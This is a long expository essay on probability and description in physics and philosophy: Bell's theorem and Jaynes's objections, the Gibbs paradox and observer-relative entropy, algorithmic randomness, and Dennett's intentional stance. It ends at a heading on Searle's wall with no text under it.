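This can have an ordinary explanation. If someone puts the two gloves of a pair in separate boxes and sends them to different cities, a person who opens one box and finds a left glove knows at once that the other glove is a right one, though nothing travels between the boxes. Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued in 1935 that the particles must likewise carry their results with them, and that quantum theory is therefore incomplete.

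Bell asked whether this explanation could work when the physicists measure along different directions. Call their directions a and b and their results A and B. Let λ stand for everything about the particles that could affect the results, including whatever quantum theory omits. If neither measurement influences the other, Bell reasoned, then:

P(A, B | a, b) = ∫ P(A | a, λ) P(B | b, λ) ρ(λ) dλ

where ρ(λ) is the probability distribution of λ. The first result depends on a and λ, the second on b and λ. Bell showed in 1964 that no formula of this kind gives all the probabilities of quantum theory.

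Jaynes replied that Bell had mistaken logical inference for causal influence. By the product rule, the first factor should be P(A | B, a, b, λ). Bell had left out B and b because a distant measurement can't affect A. But in the urn, the second draw tells us about the first without affecting it, and Jaynes argued that B could tell us about A in the same way. According to him, only a logical inference travelled faster than light. He also objected that Bell had left out some local theories, such as one in which λ oscillates and the exact moment of measurement determines the result.

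Gill, a mathematical statistician, answered the first objection with an example about pairs of dice. In half the pairs, both dice have only the numbers 1, 2 and 3, twice each, and in the other half they have only 4, 5 and 6. Someone sends one die of a pair to Amsterdam and the other to Baghdad. The probability of a 5 in Amsterdam is 1/6, and it rises to 1/3 after news of a 4 in Baghdad, which is the kind of inference Jaynes described. But for someone who already knows that the dice have only 4, 5 and 6, the probability is 1/3 from the start, and the news from Baghdad doesn't change it. Bell left out B because λ already includes everything that B could reveal about A. Jaynes's urn also meets Bell's condition if λ includes the order in which the balls will come out.

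Potvin also points out, in *Influence and Inference in Bell's Theorem*, that Bell didn't derive his formula from probability theory alone. Bell started from a physical picture in which each particle meets its own detector, and wrote down the probabilities that follow. The product rule holds in every physical picture, including those with faster-than-light influences, so it can't replace an assumption that excludes such influences. Potvin gives a simple model in which each particle has a definite spin direction and responds to its detector as a single quantum particle would. When the detectors point the same way, this model gives matching results a quarter of the time, whereas quantum theory predicts that the results never match.

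*On Bell-Like Inequalities for Testing Local Realism* (2014) points out a more sympathetic way to read Jaynes. Perhaps he saw that Bell had made an extra assumption and denied that it follows from the absence of distant influences. Some physicists still defend a version of this view. *New Prospects for a Causally Local Formulation of Quantum Theory* (2024) traces Bell's condition to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two events are correlated and neither influences the other, they must have a common cause, and the correlation must disappear for anyone who takes that cause into account. If some correlations have no such cause, a theory could break Bell's condition without any influence travelling faster than light.

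This doesn't help the theories Jaynes hoped for, in which hidden causes determine every result. If a and λ determine whether A is up or down, the probability of A is already 0 or 1, and learning B can't change it. Bell's formula needs no further principle for such theories.

### The inequality and the experiments

The American physicists John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt turned Bell's argument into a practical test in 1969, now called the CHSH inequality after their initials. Each physicist chooses at random between two directions, and writes down +1 for up and −1 for down. Suppose the particles carry their results with them. Then there are definite numbers x₁ and x₂ that the first physicist would get in her two directions, and y₁ and y₂ for the second. Consider:

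x₁y₂ − x₁y₁ − x₂y₁ − x₂y₂ = x₁(y₂ − y₁) − x₂(y₁ + y₂)

If y₁ and y₂ are equal, the first bracket is zero, and if they are opposite, the second is zero. The other bracket is 2 or −2, so the whole expression is also 2 or −2. Its average over many pairs, which physicists call S, can't exceed 2.

In quantum theory, the average product of the two results is −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the directions. If the first physicist chooses between 0° and 90° and the second between 45° and 135°, one of the four averages is 0.71 and the other three are −0.71. S is therefore 2√2, or about 2.83.

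No one can measure a particle in both directions at once, so experimenters estimate each average from different pairs. This method is valid if the random choice of directions is independent of λ. In 1998 Gregor Weihs and colleagues measured 14,573 pairs of photons at stations linked by optical fibre. Their four averages were 0.71, −0.70, −0.61 and −0.71, which give S = 2.73.

But they had lost most of their photons. If λ affected which photons reached the detectors, the ones they counted could have broken the inequality even if all the photons together obeyed it. Other experiments caught nearly every particle, but their stations were so close together that a signal could have passed between them in time. A *loophole-free* experiment avoids both problems. *Comment on "Quantum correlations are weaved by the spinors of the Euclidean primitives"* (Gill, 2021) lists four, the first in Delft in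 2015 and the others in Vienna, Boulder and Munich.

Bas Hensen and colleagues in Delft used electrons in diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart and obtained an S of 2.42 from 245 trials. One can also score such a test as a game, in which the two sides win a trial if their results match for one combination of directions and differ for the other three. If the particles carry their results with them, the two sides can win at most 75% of trials on average, while quantum theory allows 85%. In Delft they won 80%. At the 75% limit, luck would produce a score at least that high about 4% of the time, so the Delft result was not conclusive by itself. In the Vienna experiment the corresponding probability was below one in 10³⁰.

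Gill worked out how to judge such experiments before making a public bet with the mathematician Luigi Accardi, who claimed that he could imitate the quantum results on ordinary computers. In Gill's version, coin tosses choose the directions, and each of two computers must produce its result without receiving the other's direction. The computers may exchange any information between trials. They can also have synchronised clocks, so the rules allow an oscillating λ of the kind Jaynes suggested. In a run of 15,000 trials, the probability of reaching the quantum value is less than 10⁻³².

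The only probabilities in this argument are those of the coin tosses. Jaynes would have said they describe ignorance, and a frequentist would say they describe long series of tosses, but neither would expect to see an event with a probability of 10⁻³². Gill concluded that Bell's theorem has almost nothing to do with how one interprets probability. Jaynes had hoped that a better understanding of probability would make the problem go away, but if Gill is right, it can't.

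Jaynes seems to have partly recognized this. At the meeting where he presented his criticism, he heard the physicist Steve Gull argue that no one can program two separate computers to reproduce the quantum results. Jaynes thought Gull's argument might lead to a more convincing test than Bell's, and asked for a year to look for its hidden assumptions. In *Gull's theorem revisited*, Gill (2020) found and filled a gap in the proof about how the computers share random numbers.

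The experiments rule out only one kind of ignorance, in which the particles carry local instructions that we haven't read, so nature could still be deterministic. In the American physicist David Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions, which together with the quantum state determine every result. The probabilities come entirely from ignorance of where the particles started, but measuring one particle can instantly affect another far away. Someone could avoid this instant effect by supposing that the random choice of directions was never independent of λ. Gill finds it inconceivable that coin tosses, electronic circuits and experimenters' brains could be so well coordinated and yet seem random in every other way.

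### Whether the quantum state is knowledge

Physicists calculate these probabilities from a *quantum state*, a mathematical description of how someone prepared the system. Jaynes suggested that two different quantum states might represent the same physical situation, just as two people can assign different probabilities to the same coin toss. In 2012 Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph proved a theorem against this idea.

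They first defined what it would mean for a quantum state to be knowledge. Suppose one person knows that a die shows an even number, and another knows that it shows a prime. Their information differs, but if the die shows a 2, both are right. If quantum states are like this, photons prepared in two different states will sometimes have the same λ.

Suppose an experimenter can polarise a photon vertically or at 45 degrees, and each preparation has a probability of at least q of producing a λ that the other could also have produced. If the experimenter prepares two photons separately, choosing one of the two polarisations for each, there are four possible combinations. With a probability of at least q², each photon has a λ that either polarisation could have produced, so the two λs are compatible with all four combinations.

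Quantum theory allows a joint measurement on the two photons with four possible results, each of which has zero probability for one of the four combinations. When the photons are in the ambiguous condition, the measuring device has to give some result, but nothing in the photons rules out the one that quantum theory forbids, so the device will sometimes give it. If quantum theory is right, q must be zero. For states that are more alike, the proof uses more than two photons.

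The theorem assumes that quantum predictions are correct, that each system has a real physical condition λ that fixes the probabilities of its measurement results, and that systems prepared separately have independent λs. Under these assumptions, different *pure* states (states like those in the example, which carry as much information as quantum theory allows) always correspond to different physical conditions. Later in 2012, Peter Lewis, David Jennings, Barrett and Rudolph showed that this conclusion can fail without the third assumption, by constructing a model in which two different states can share the same λ.

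The theorem leaves open the view that the probabilities express ignorance of something other than the quantum state. Bohm's theory is consistent with the theorem, because Bohm treated the state as a physical fact and the particles' positions as unknown.

Christopher Fuchs, Rüdiger Schack and other supporters of *QBism* (originally short for "quantum Bayesianism") reject the second assumption. For them, a quantum state expresses one person's degrees of belief about what they will experience if they measure something, with no λ behind it. The rule for calculating quantum probabilities works like an extra consistency requirement, added to those that stop a bookmaker from profiting with certainty. When a physicist measures one particle of a pair and changes the state she assigns to the other, she changes only her expectations, not the distant particle. Jaynes said much the same about Bell.

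But QBists think that measuring a particle creates the result and that nothing determined it beforehand, so she was not ignorant of a result that already existed. They treat all probabilities as personal and nature as indeterminate, and Jaynes's two forms of the fallacy leave little room for that combination. It also has a drawback he was unwilling to accept. Jaynes wanted to know what really happens when an atom emits light, and he thought there had to be something physically real in the parts of quantum theory that predict the colours of that light. QBists have a harder time explaining why everyone who measures those colours gets the same ones.

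Jaynes was right that ignorance alone doesn't show that nature is indeterminate. In Bohm's theory, for example, quantum outcomes are determined even though we can't predict them. But in other theories quantum states collapse at random moments, so some probabilities are physical chances, and physicists have not yet distinguished these theories from Bohm's by experiment. Pointing out the mind projection fallacy doesn't rule them out. If they are right, a physicist who knew everything about a fluorine-18 atom would still give it a probability of 1/2 of surviving the next 110 minutes.

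## Entropy and randomness: relative to a description, yet measurable

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a large-scale description, so it depends on the description chosen. A physicist who knew the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas would have no use for the gas's entropy.

### Counting the states that fit a description

An experimenter describes a bottle of gas by a few quantities, such as its temperature, volume and amount. Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, remarked that there are seldom more than four. These *macrovariables* define the gas's *macrostate*. Its *microstate* is the position and velocity of every molecule, and an enormous number of microstates fit any one macrostate. If W is that number (strictly, the volume they fill in the space of all possible positions and velocities), the entropy is

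S = k ln W

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin (J/K).

If the experimenter adds a macrovariable, fewer microstates may fit the description, and the entropy then falls. A single microstate has no entropy of its own, so two experimenters using different macrovariables can assign different entropies to a gas in the same microstate without either being wrong. Each microstate does have a definite energy, so they can't both be right if they assign different total energies.

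### Mixing two gases

A partition divides a box in half, with one mole of gas on each side at the same temperature and pressure. If the gases are different, removing the partition lets each spread into twice its original volume, which doubles each molecule's possible positions. For N molecules, W grows by a factor of 2^N and the entropy rises by Nk ln 2. For one mole this is R ln 2, where R is the gas constant, 8.314 J/K per mole. The two gases together gain 2R ln 2, or about 11.5 J/K. If both sides hold the same gas, removing the partition doesn't raise the entropy.

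The American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs noticed in the 1870s that the entropy increase is the same however slightly the two gases differ. It remains 11.5 J/K until they are identical, when it drops to zero. This drop became known as the Gibbs paradox, and for decades textbooks taught that only quantum theory could resolve it.

Jaynes found a simpler explanation in Gibbs's early work. To undo the mixing of two different gases, an experimenter must return each kind of molecule to its own side. To undo the mixing of one gas with itself, they need only put the partition back, because everything they observe is then as it was before, even if individual molecules have changed sides. The sudden change is in what the experimenter means by restoring the gas, not in how the molecules behave.

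A small example shows where the difference comes from. Ten molecules of one gas start on the left and ten of another on the right. Fay can tell the gases apart and Ed can't. If we track only which half each molecule is in, one arrangement fits Fay's description before the mixing and 184,756 fit Ed's, because he knows only that there are ten molecules on each side. Afterwards each molecule can be in either half, so both count 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, arrangements. W grows about a millionfold for Fay but less than sixfold for Ed.

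Entropy increases by 20 *bits* (the logarithm of W to base 2) for Fay and 2.5 for Ed. With a mole of each gas, her increase is 1.2 × 10²⁴ bits, one for each molecule, and his is about 40, far too small to measure. They agree about the mixed gas, but Fay knew more about the unmixed gas. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) also treats all the compatible states as equally probable, and describes entropy as a measure of ignorance rather than disorder.

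### Work that only one of them can get

Jaynes showed that Fay's 11.5 J/K has physical consequences. He imagined that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which have behaved identically in every experiment so far. Physicists today would correctly predict all their measurements by assuming that mixing argon with argon leaves the entropy unchanged. In the next century, someone discovers Whifnium, an element that lets A2 through but not A1.

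Fay puts A1 on the left and A2 on the right, and places a piston made of Whifnium beside the partition. When she removes the partition, A2 passes through the piston, but A1 pushes against it. If she lets the piston move slowly, A1 expands into the whole box and does work equal to the temperature times R ln 2, about 1.7 kilojoules at 300 K. A second piston, made of a metal that lets only A1 through, extracts the same amount of work from A2. The total, about 3.5 kilojoules, would lift a 70-kilogram person five metres. The energy comes from heat that flows into the box from its surroundings.

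To Ed, the argon is in the same state at the end as at the start, and heat has turned entirely into work. This seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics, which forbids a decrease in total entropy. Fay sees no violation, because the argon's entropy has risen by as much as the surroundings' entropy has fallen.

Jaynes had explained in 1989 why the second law allows such a trick. By the laws of mechanics, a set of microstates keeps the same total volume as it evolves. So no procedure can reliably move a system from a macrostate with a large W to one with a smaller W, just as nobody can pump all the water from a full tank into a smaller one. But this limit applies only to someone who controls only the chosen macrovariables. Fay also controls the positions of the pistons, which are not among Ed's variables. A third experimenter who knew that A2 was itself a mixture could trick Fay in the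 same way. Jaynes advised anyone who sees an apparent violation to look for a variable they have missed.

Jaynes said that Ed and Fay differ in information, but they also differ in equipment. If Fay had read about A1 and A2 but had no pistons, she couldn't extract the work. If Ed installed the pistons by accident, he would extract it without understanding why. Jaynes didn't need to separate the two differences because in his story the discovery of Whifnium provides both the information and the equipment.

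The result that Ed can't extract work applies to classical gases. Yadin, Morris and Adesso (2020), in *Mixing indistinguishable systems leads to a quantum Gibbs paradox*, found that in quantum theory an observer who can't directly distinguish two gases can still extract work by mixing them. For large systems, this observer can extract as much work as one who can fully distinguish the gases. The classical method undercounts the microstates for such an observer. So even after specifying the macrovariables, one needs the right physics to calculate how much work an observer can extract.

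### Entropy in the laboratory

Someone might object that chemists measure entropy as they measure anything else, without having to consider what the chemist knows. According to standard tables, a mole of argon at 25°C has an entropy of about 155 J/K. Chemists can obtain such figures by warming a sample from near absolute zero, dividing each small amount of heat by the temperature at which it enters, and adding up the results.

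Jaynes answered a version of this objection by saying that the number of fish someone catches is an objective fact, even though it depends on how much they know about fish. The example shows that knowledge can affect a measurable result, but a fish count doesn't measure the angler's knowledge. His analysis of how entropy is measured gives a better reply. Adding up heat divided by temperature along a path between two states gives only the difference in their entropy. It can't determine how entropy depends on anything that stays fixed along that path.

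Warming a sealed bottle of argon doesn't separate or mix A1 and A2, so Ed and Fay would record the same heat and calculate the same change in entropy. That result couldn't settle their disagreement about mixing. When Fay uses her pistons, the two kinds do mix, and the heat that enters, divided by the temperature, is 11.5 J/K. Ed can check her heat readings and her arithmetic, but without a variable that distinguishes A1 from A2, he can't interpret the figure as a change in the argon's entropy.

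Once someone has chosen the variables, they cannot also choose the entropy. If Fay includes the pistons and still says that mixing adds no entropy, she will predict no work but get 3.5 kilojoules of it. If she puts the pistons away and goes back to Ed's variables, her predictions will be as good as his. A similar question arose when chemists discovered isotopes, atoms of one element with different masses. Jaynes found textbooks confused about whether to include the entropy of mixing them. The answer depends on whether anything in the experiment separates the isotopes.

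### Whether anyone can detect randomness

Jaynes was harsher about randomness, which he called a "slippery, undefined, and unverifiable notion". In his 1990 paper, he wrote that there can be no statistical test for it, just as there is none for ugliness or foolishness. Suppose a radiation counter clicks with exactly the frequencies of the Poisson distribution. One could write a hundred computer programs that produce the same frequencies, each using a complicated rule that determines every click from the earlier ones. Someone who didn't know the rule would have almost no chance of finding it by collecting more data.

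Probability theory alone doesn't define randomness for a single sequence. As Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) point out in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, 100 heads in a row are as probable as any other sequence of 100 fair tosses, though they hardly look random. Entropy doesn't help either, because it describes a set of possibilities rather than any one of them. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, Andrei Kolmogorov (1968) began with an entropy of this kind, log₂ N for a variable with N possible values, and then proposed a measure based on computation. Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently had the same idea in the 1960s.

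The *algorithmic complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = the smallest number of bits in any program that outputs x

A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. Most strings can't be printed by a program much shorter than one that contains the whole string. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. By this definition, a string is random if no program much shorter than the string outputs it.

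The first million binary digits of pi pass the usual statistical tests, but a short program can calculate them, so they are not random in this sense. A long output from one of Jaynes's programs is not random either, if the program is short. The definition applies to the string, not to the process that produced it. A fair coin could produce a million heads, and that string would have a short description.

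This definition answers Jaynes's complaint that randomness is undefined, but much of his complaint that it is unverifiable remains. Finding a short program for a string proves that the string is not random, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is, and no general method can settle the question. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the standard proof. Suppose a program could calculate the complexity of every string. A second program could then go through all strings in order and output the first with a complexity above a billion bits. The second program needs only the first program, a few instructions and the number one billion, so it could be far shorter than a billion bits. But then a short program outputs a string that has no short program, which is a contradiction.

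### How much the programming language matters

The definition has a hidden argument, because a program must be in some language. Python has a built-in command for a task that takes many lines in another language, so the shortest programs differ in length. The *invariance theorem* limits the difference. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that for every string x:

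|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program in one language that runs programs in another. Putting a LISP interpreter written in Python in front of the shortest LISP program for x gives a Python program that outputs x. The shortest Python program for x is therefore longer than the shortest LISP program by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with the languages swapped, so c is the length of the longer interpreter, which depends on the two languages but not on x.

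Suppose c is 10,000 bits. If a long text has a complexity of 600,000 bits in one language, its complexity in the other is between 590,000 and 610,000. The theorem is useless for a string of 100 bits, because a program that prints the string needs little more than 100 bits in any ordinary language, so the two complexities could not differ by 10,000 anyway.

*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to make a chosen string simple by changing an existing language so that one very short program outputs it. The results of a hundred coin tosses could then have a complexity of one bit. The invariance theorem still holds, but *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that its constant can be arbitrarily large.

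The constant c can matter for long strings too, if their complexity is low. A million zeros and a million alternating zeros and ones both have very short programs, and which string is simpler may depend on which of two languages is used. Two strings are guaranteed to have the same order of complexity in both languages only if their complexities differ by more than 2c in one of them. People who prefer simple explanations face the same difficulty when the candidate explanations are all short, as guesses about an animal's or a machine's goal often are.

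Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could single out one language without being arbitrary. In a passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, he supposed that the complexities given by reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, rather than tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* would be almost the same in all of them. The theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Observers who disagree about a velocity can convert each other's figures exactly from the relative motion of their frames. Ed's own measurements of argon don't let him convert another experimenter's entropy figure into his, or even put a bound on the difference. If the gas consisted of m equally common kinds, mixing them from separate containers at the same temperature and pressure would add R ln m to the entropy of each mole. Ed would have to know m to tell how far a better-equipped experimenter might disagree with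 him, and nothing he controls depends on m.

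## The intentional stance and the dispute over what it describes

Ed and Fay could choose their variables, but that choice determined the entropy. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett took a similar view of beliefs and desires. He held that anyone may decide to treat a machine, an animal or a person as a rational agent, but that how well this predicts its behaviour is a matter of fact. His critics reply that something could be predictable in this way and still have no beliefs.

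### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined playing chess against a computer and described three methods of predicting its moves, which he called stances.

A player who takes the *physical stance* predicts what the computer will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, the player could trace a move's electrical effects through every circuit until the computer prints its reply, but in practice nobody could finish the calculation. The stance is more useful for breakdowns, since anyone can predict that an unplugged computer will not reply.

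Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that the machine will work as designed. A player with a copy of the program could work out the computer's next move by following the instructions by hand, without knowing what the computer is made of. This method fails if a part breaks.

Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. The player can still take the *intentional stance*, which means assuming the computer will choose the most rational move and trying to work out what that is. (Philosophers call a mental state intentional if it is about something, such as a belief about a cat.) The prediction fails if the computer breaks down or plays badly, or if the player isn't good enough to find the best move. Even so, Dennett later estimated that a player using the intentional stance can usually rule out about 90% of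 the legal moves.

All three stances apply to the same computer, and a person can switch between them. Dennett suggested the intentional stance for someone playing against it, the design stance for someone improving the program, and the physical stance for someone repairing the machine.

### The intentional strategy

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the third method in more detail:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
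2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to satisfy those desires in the light of those beliefs.

Dennett's 1971 paper gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. The mouse ought to believe the cat and the cheese are where it sees them, and it ought to want to eat and to stay alive. So we predict, without knowing anything about its brain or training, that it will go to the cheese.

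Dennett's rule for the second step was to attribute to the agent all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. People in a room could easily count how many others wear glasses, but they usually have no reason to, so we don't assume they know. False beliefs need a special explanation, which itself relies mostly on true beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on a bar stool still knows that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

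For the third step, one starts with basic desires such as survival, food and comfort, and adds desires for whatever the agent believes will best satisfy them. One also assumes at first that the agent is perfectly rational, and lowers this estimate of its rationality if it makes mistakes.

To apply the word "ought" in these rules, the predictor has to judge what it would be reasonable to believe and want. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, the rules may give no clear answer. Dennett thought that in such cases there is no fact about exactly what the person believes.

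The strategy can be very efficient. Someone overhears a telephone call in which Mrs Gardner learns that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The listener can predict that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. Someone predicting this from physics would have to track every relevant object on the way, including a car that the husband brakes to avoid five miles from home. Dennett treated the strategy's success with people as obvious and gave no error rates.

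### Triangles with motives

People often take the intentional stance without deciding to. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a section that opened and closed like a door. Only one student described the film almost entirely in terms of geometrical shapes. The others described the actions of living beings, usually people. In one account, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

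Heider and Simmel asked a second group to interpret the shapes as people, so only the first group's answers show what viewers do unprompted. They also designed the film, and randomly moving shapes might have produced fewer stories.

The experiment shows that people adopt the stance easily, but it doesn't show that the stance works, because the students didn't have to predict anything. Jaynes's account of the weather gods assumed that people readily see a will behind movement, and the experiment supports that assumption. But the triangles had no desires, and the students presumably knew this, so how easily someone sees motives in a thing is poor evidence that the thing has them.

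### The lectern and the thermostat

A definition of believers based on predictive success may include too much. Dennett's example was the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and so does the lectern. Dennett did not count it as a believer, because everyone already knew it would stay put, and the belief and desire he had chosen to fit that behaviour added no predictive power.

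The thermostat was the simplest case Dennett was willing to consider. We can say that it turns on the boiler because it believes the room is too cold and wants it to be warmer. But it has no concept of a room or a boiler. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently, so it is more careful to say only that it believes some A is too F.

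Dennett imagined giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to expect cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to connect the device to something else and still have it work, so fewer interpretations of its internal states fit. The computer scientist John McCarthy similarly argued that the longer a text in secret code is, the less likely it is that two unrelated solutions both make sense of it. People are far more complex than any thermostat, but Dennett saw no point between the two at which real belief begins.

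In 1971 he had written that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it, and that his definition did not say such systems really have beliefs. By 1981 he had taken the stronger position that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and in many situations is a believer in the fullest sense.

This view is a form of *interpretationism*, which holds that to have beliefs and desires is to be well predicted as a rational holder of them. Dennett thought that belief was objective but detectable only by using the intentional strategy. He contrasted this with two simpler views. The first treats having a belief like having a virus, an objective internal condition that observers can only guess at from outside. The second treats it like having style, which depends on the judge's interests.

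### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to explain what the strategy detects. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, a program had alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, giving the frame five black bars. The program had then added noise by changing dots at random, more in some frames than in others.

Transmitting a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett, drawing on Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, says a pattern exists in the data if some description of the data takes fewer than 900 bits, whether or not anyone has found that description.

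If 1% of the dots are wrong, one can transmit the rule for the bars and then the positions of nine exceptions. At ten bits for each position, the exceptions take 90 bits. If 25% are wrong, listing 225 exceptions in this way would take 2,250 bits, which is much worse than transmitting every dot. But a more efficient code needs only about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

bits for the exceptions, where p is the proportion of wrong dots. For p = 0.25 this is about 730, so the bars are still a real pattern if the rule takes fewer than 170 bits. For p = 0.5 it is 900, and the rule no longer saves anything.

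Predicting the next dot doesn't require an exact copy. Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the dots. Jones uses the simple rule for the bars and is wrong about one dot in three. Brown has found a complicated regularity in what Jones calls noise, and is wrong about only one in twenty. If each bet is a dollar at even odds, Jones makes an average of 33 cents per bet and Brown makes 90. But if Jones's rule is easy enough that he can place three bets in the time Brown places one, Jones earns slightly more.

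Brown's pattern is more accurate, but he can't call Jones's an illusion, because Jones wins steadily by betting on it. How much accuracy to give up for simplicity depends on how much harm an error would do and how much time there is to calculate. Jones and Brown can choose differently without either being wrong about the dots.

Dennett's test has a weakness, because it still seems to justify attributing beliefs and goals to the lectern. "It believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there" is much shorter than a list of the lectern's positions at every second, and it predicts them all. But "it stays put" is shorter still and predicts just as well. A test of whether attributing a goal is worthwhile should therefore compare the goal-based description with the best rival description as well as with the raw data, as some formal versions of the intentional stance do. The thermostat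 might fail this comparison, because "it turns on the boiler below 20 degrees" is also short and accurate.

### A chess player made of cells

Dennett's main example was the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. At each tick of a clock, every cell follows the same rule:

- if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, it stays as it is;
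- if exactly three are on, it is on at the next tick;
- otherwise it is off at the next tick.

Anyone who knows which cells are on can use this rule to predict the grid's future perfectly.

Some arrangements of cells last. On an otherwise empty grid, a *glider* is a group of five cells that reappears after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. An *eater* can destroy a glider in four ticks and then return to its original shape. People who know about gliders and eaters can predict much of what will happen without calculating every cell. They are taking the design stance, and their predictions may fail if stray cells damage an eater.

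One can in principle build a general-purpose computer from such parts. Dennett quotes an estimate of about 10¹³ cells for a version that can also reproduce itself, which would need a screen about three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. Such a computer could play chess against itself. An observer who knew which groups of cells represented which moves could often predict the next move by asking what White ought to do, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

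Nothing in this world is hidden or random, but the observer's method still saves work for someone who knows every cell and the rule. A being that could do the full calculation instantly wouldn't need to save work, and it isn't obvious that the chess player would be real to that being.

### What the Martians would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the same difficulty about people. He imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything we do from physics alone. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as a good engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. If being a believer depended on an observer's need for the stance, we would be believers to one another but not to the Martians.

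Dennett replied that the Martians could predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors, and still miss a real pattern. The broker could have moved his fingers in countless other ways, or another broker could have placed the order, with the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't see that these were all ways of ordering 500 shares would miss that pattern.

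"Ordering 500 shares" groups many physical events, much as a macrostate groups microstates. The Martians could calculate the effect of each finger movement and discover that the grouping works. They might have no use for it, but it would work whatever their interests were. So Dennett's argument supports the claim that the pattern is there for every observer, but not that every observer has a reason to look for it.

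Dennett and Jaynes agree that part of a description comes from the person who gives it. Someone who attributes beliefs to a computer chooses the stance, supplies a standard of rationality, and decides how much error to accept. Treating these as parts of the computer would be an example of the mind projection fallacy.

Jaynes and Dennett differ over what the description is about. For Jaynes, a probability describes someone's information, so Ann has no more use for her 1/2 once she has seen the coin. Dennett thinks an attribution of belief describes a pattern in behaviour, which is still there for an observer who knows everything. Ann's 1/2 was reasonable whichever way the coin landed, but an attribution of belief that keeps leading to false predictions is a bad one, even if it was reasonable given what the predictor knew. Dennett wrote that the decision to adopt the stance is free, but that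 the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective".

### Two interpretations of one person

Dennett allowed for a deeper disagreement than the one about the dots. Brown and Jones each attribute a set of beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. The two sets are similar and predict equally well over the long run, but they sometimes lead to opposite predictions. In Dennett's most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't.

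If Brown is right, Jones can treat his own error as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what Ella would order in a restaurant. There may be no way to tell in advance which of them will be right when they disagree. Dennett thought there might then be no further fact about which set of beliefs was really Ella's. Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett thought this comparison understated the difference between interpretations, because the two scales never lead to different predictions about the weather.

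The choice between Brown and Jones is less free than this suggests, because a third person could use both interpretations. Suppose Brown and Jones each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and they disagree on 10% of the questions, with each correct on half of those. Someone who knows only Brown's prediction should give it a probability of 0.9, for an average squared error of 0.09. Someone who knows both predictions should give the shared answer a probability of 0.94 when they agree and each answer a probability of 0.5 when they disagree, which reduces the error to 0.072.

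So part of the difference between Brown and Jones is information they could share. But combining their predictions wouldn't show which of them had described Ella's real beliefs, so Dennett's conclusion holds to that extent.

### Where the pattern comes from

Philosophers who agree that the strategy works disagree about why. Jerry Fodor thought the brain contains something like sentences in an inner language, and that beliefs would not be real without them. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a much better way to predict people and to make talk of beliefs obsolete. Dennett thought either view could turn out to be right, but that the strategy's success established neither.

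He illustrated this by producing the five bars in a second way. He started with black dots scattered most densely around five centres. A program then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots in a column and gave them all the colour of the majority. The blurred bars gradually developed sharp edges, though the program had no rule for making edges sharp. Dennett suggested that beliefs may similarly look precise because people express them in words, even if nothing equally precise exists in the brain.

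Richard Rorty doubted that the strategy's success showed anything about reality. Dennett answered with a comparison to astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns. He observed that people have become rich by selling astrological predictions, but nobody has by betting on them.

### Searle's wall

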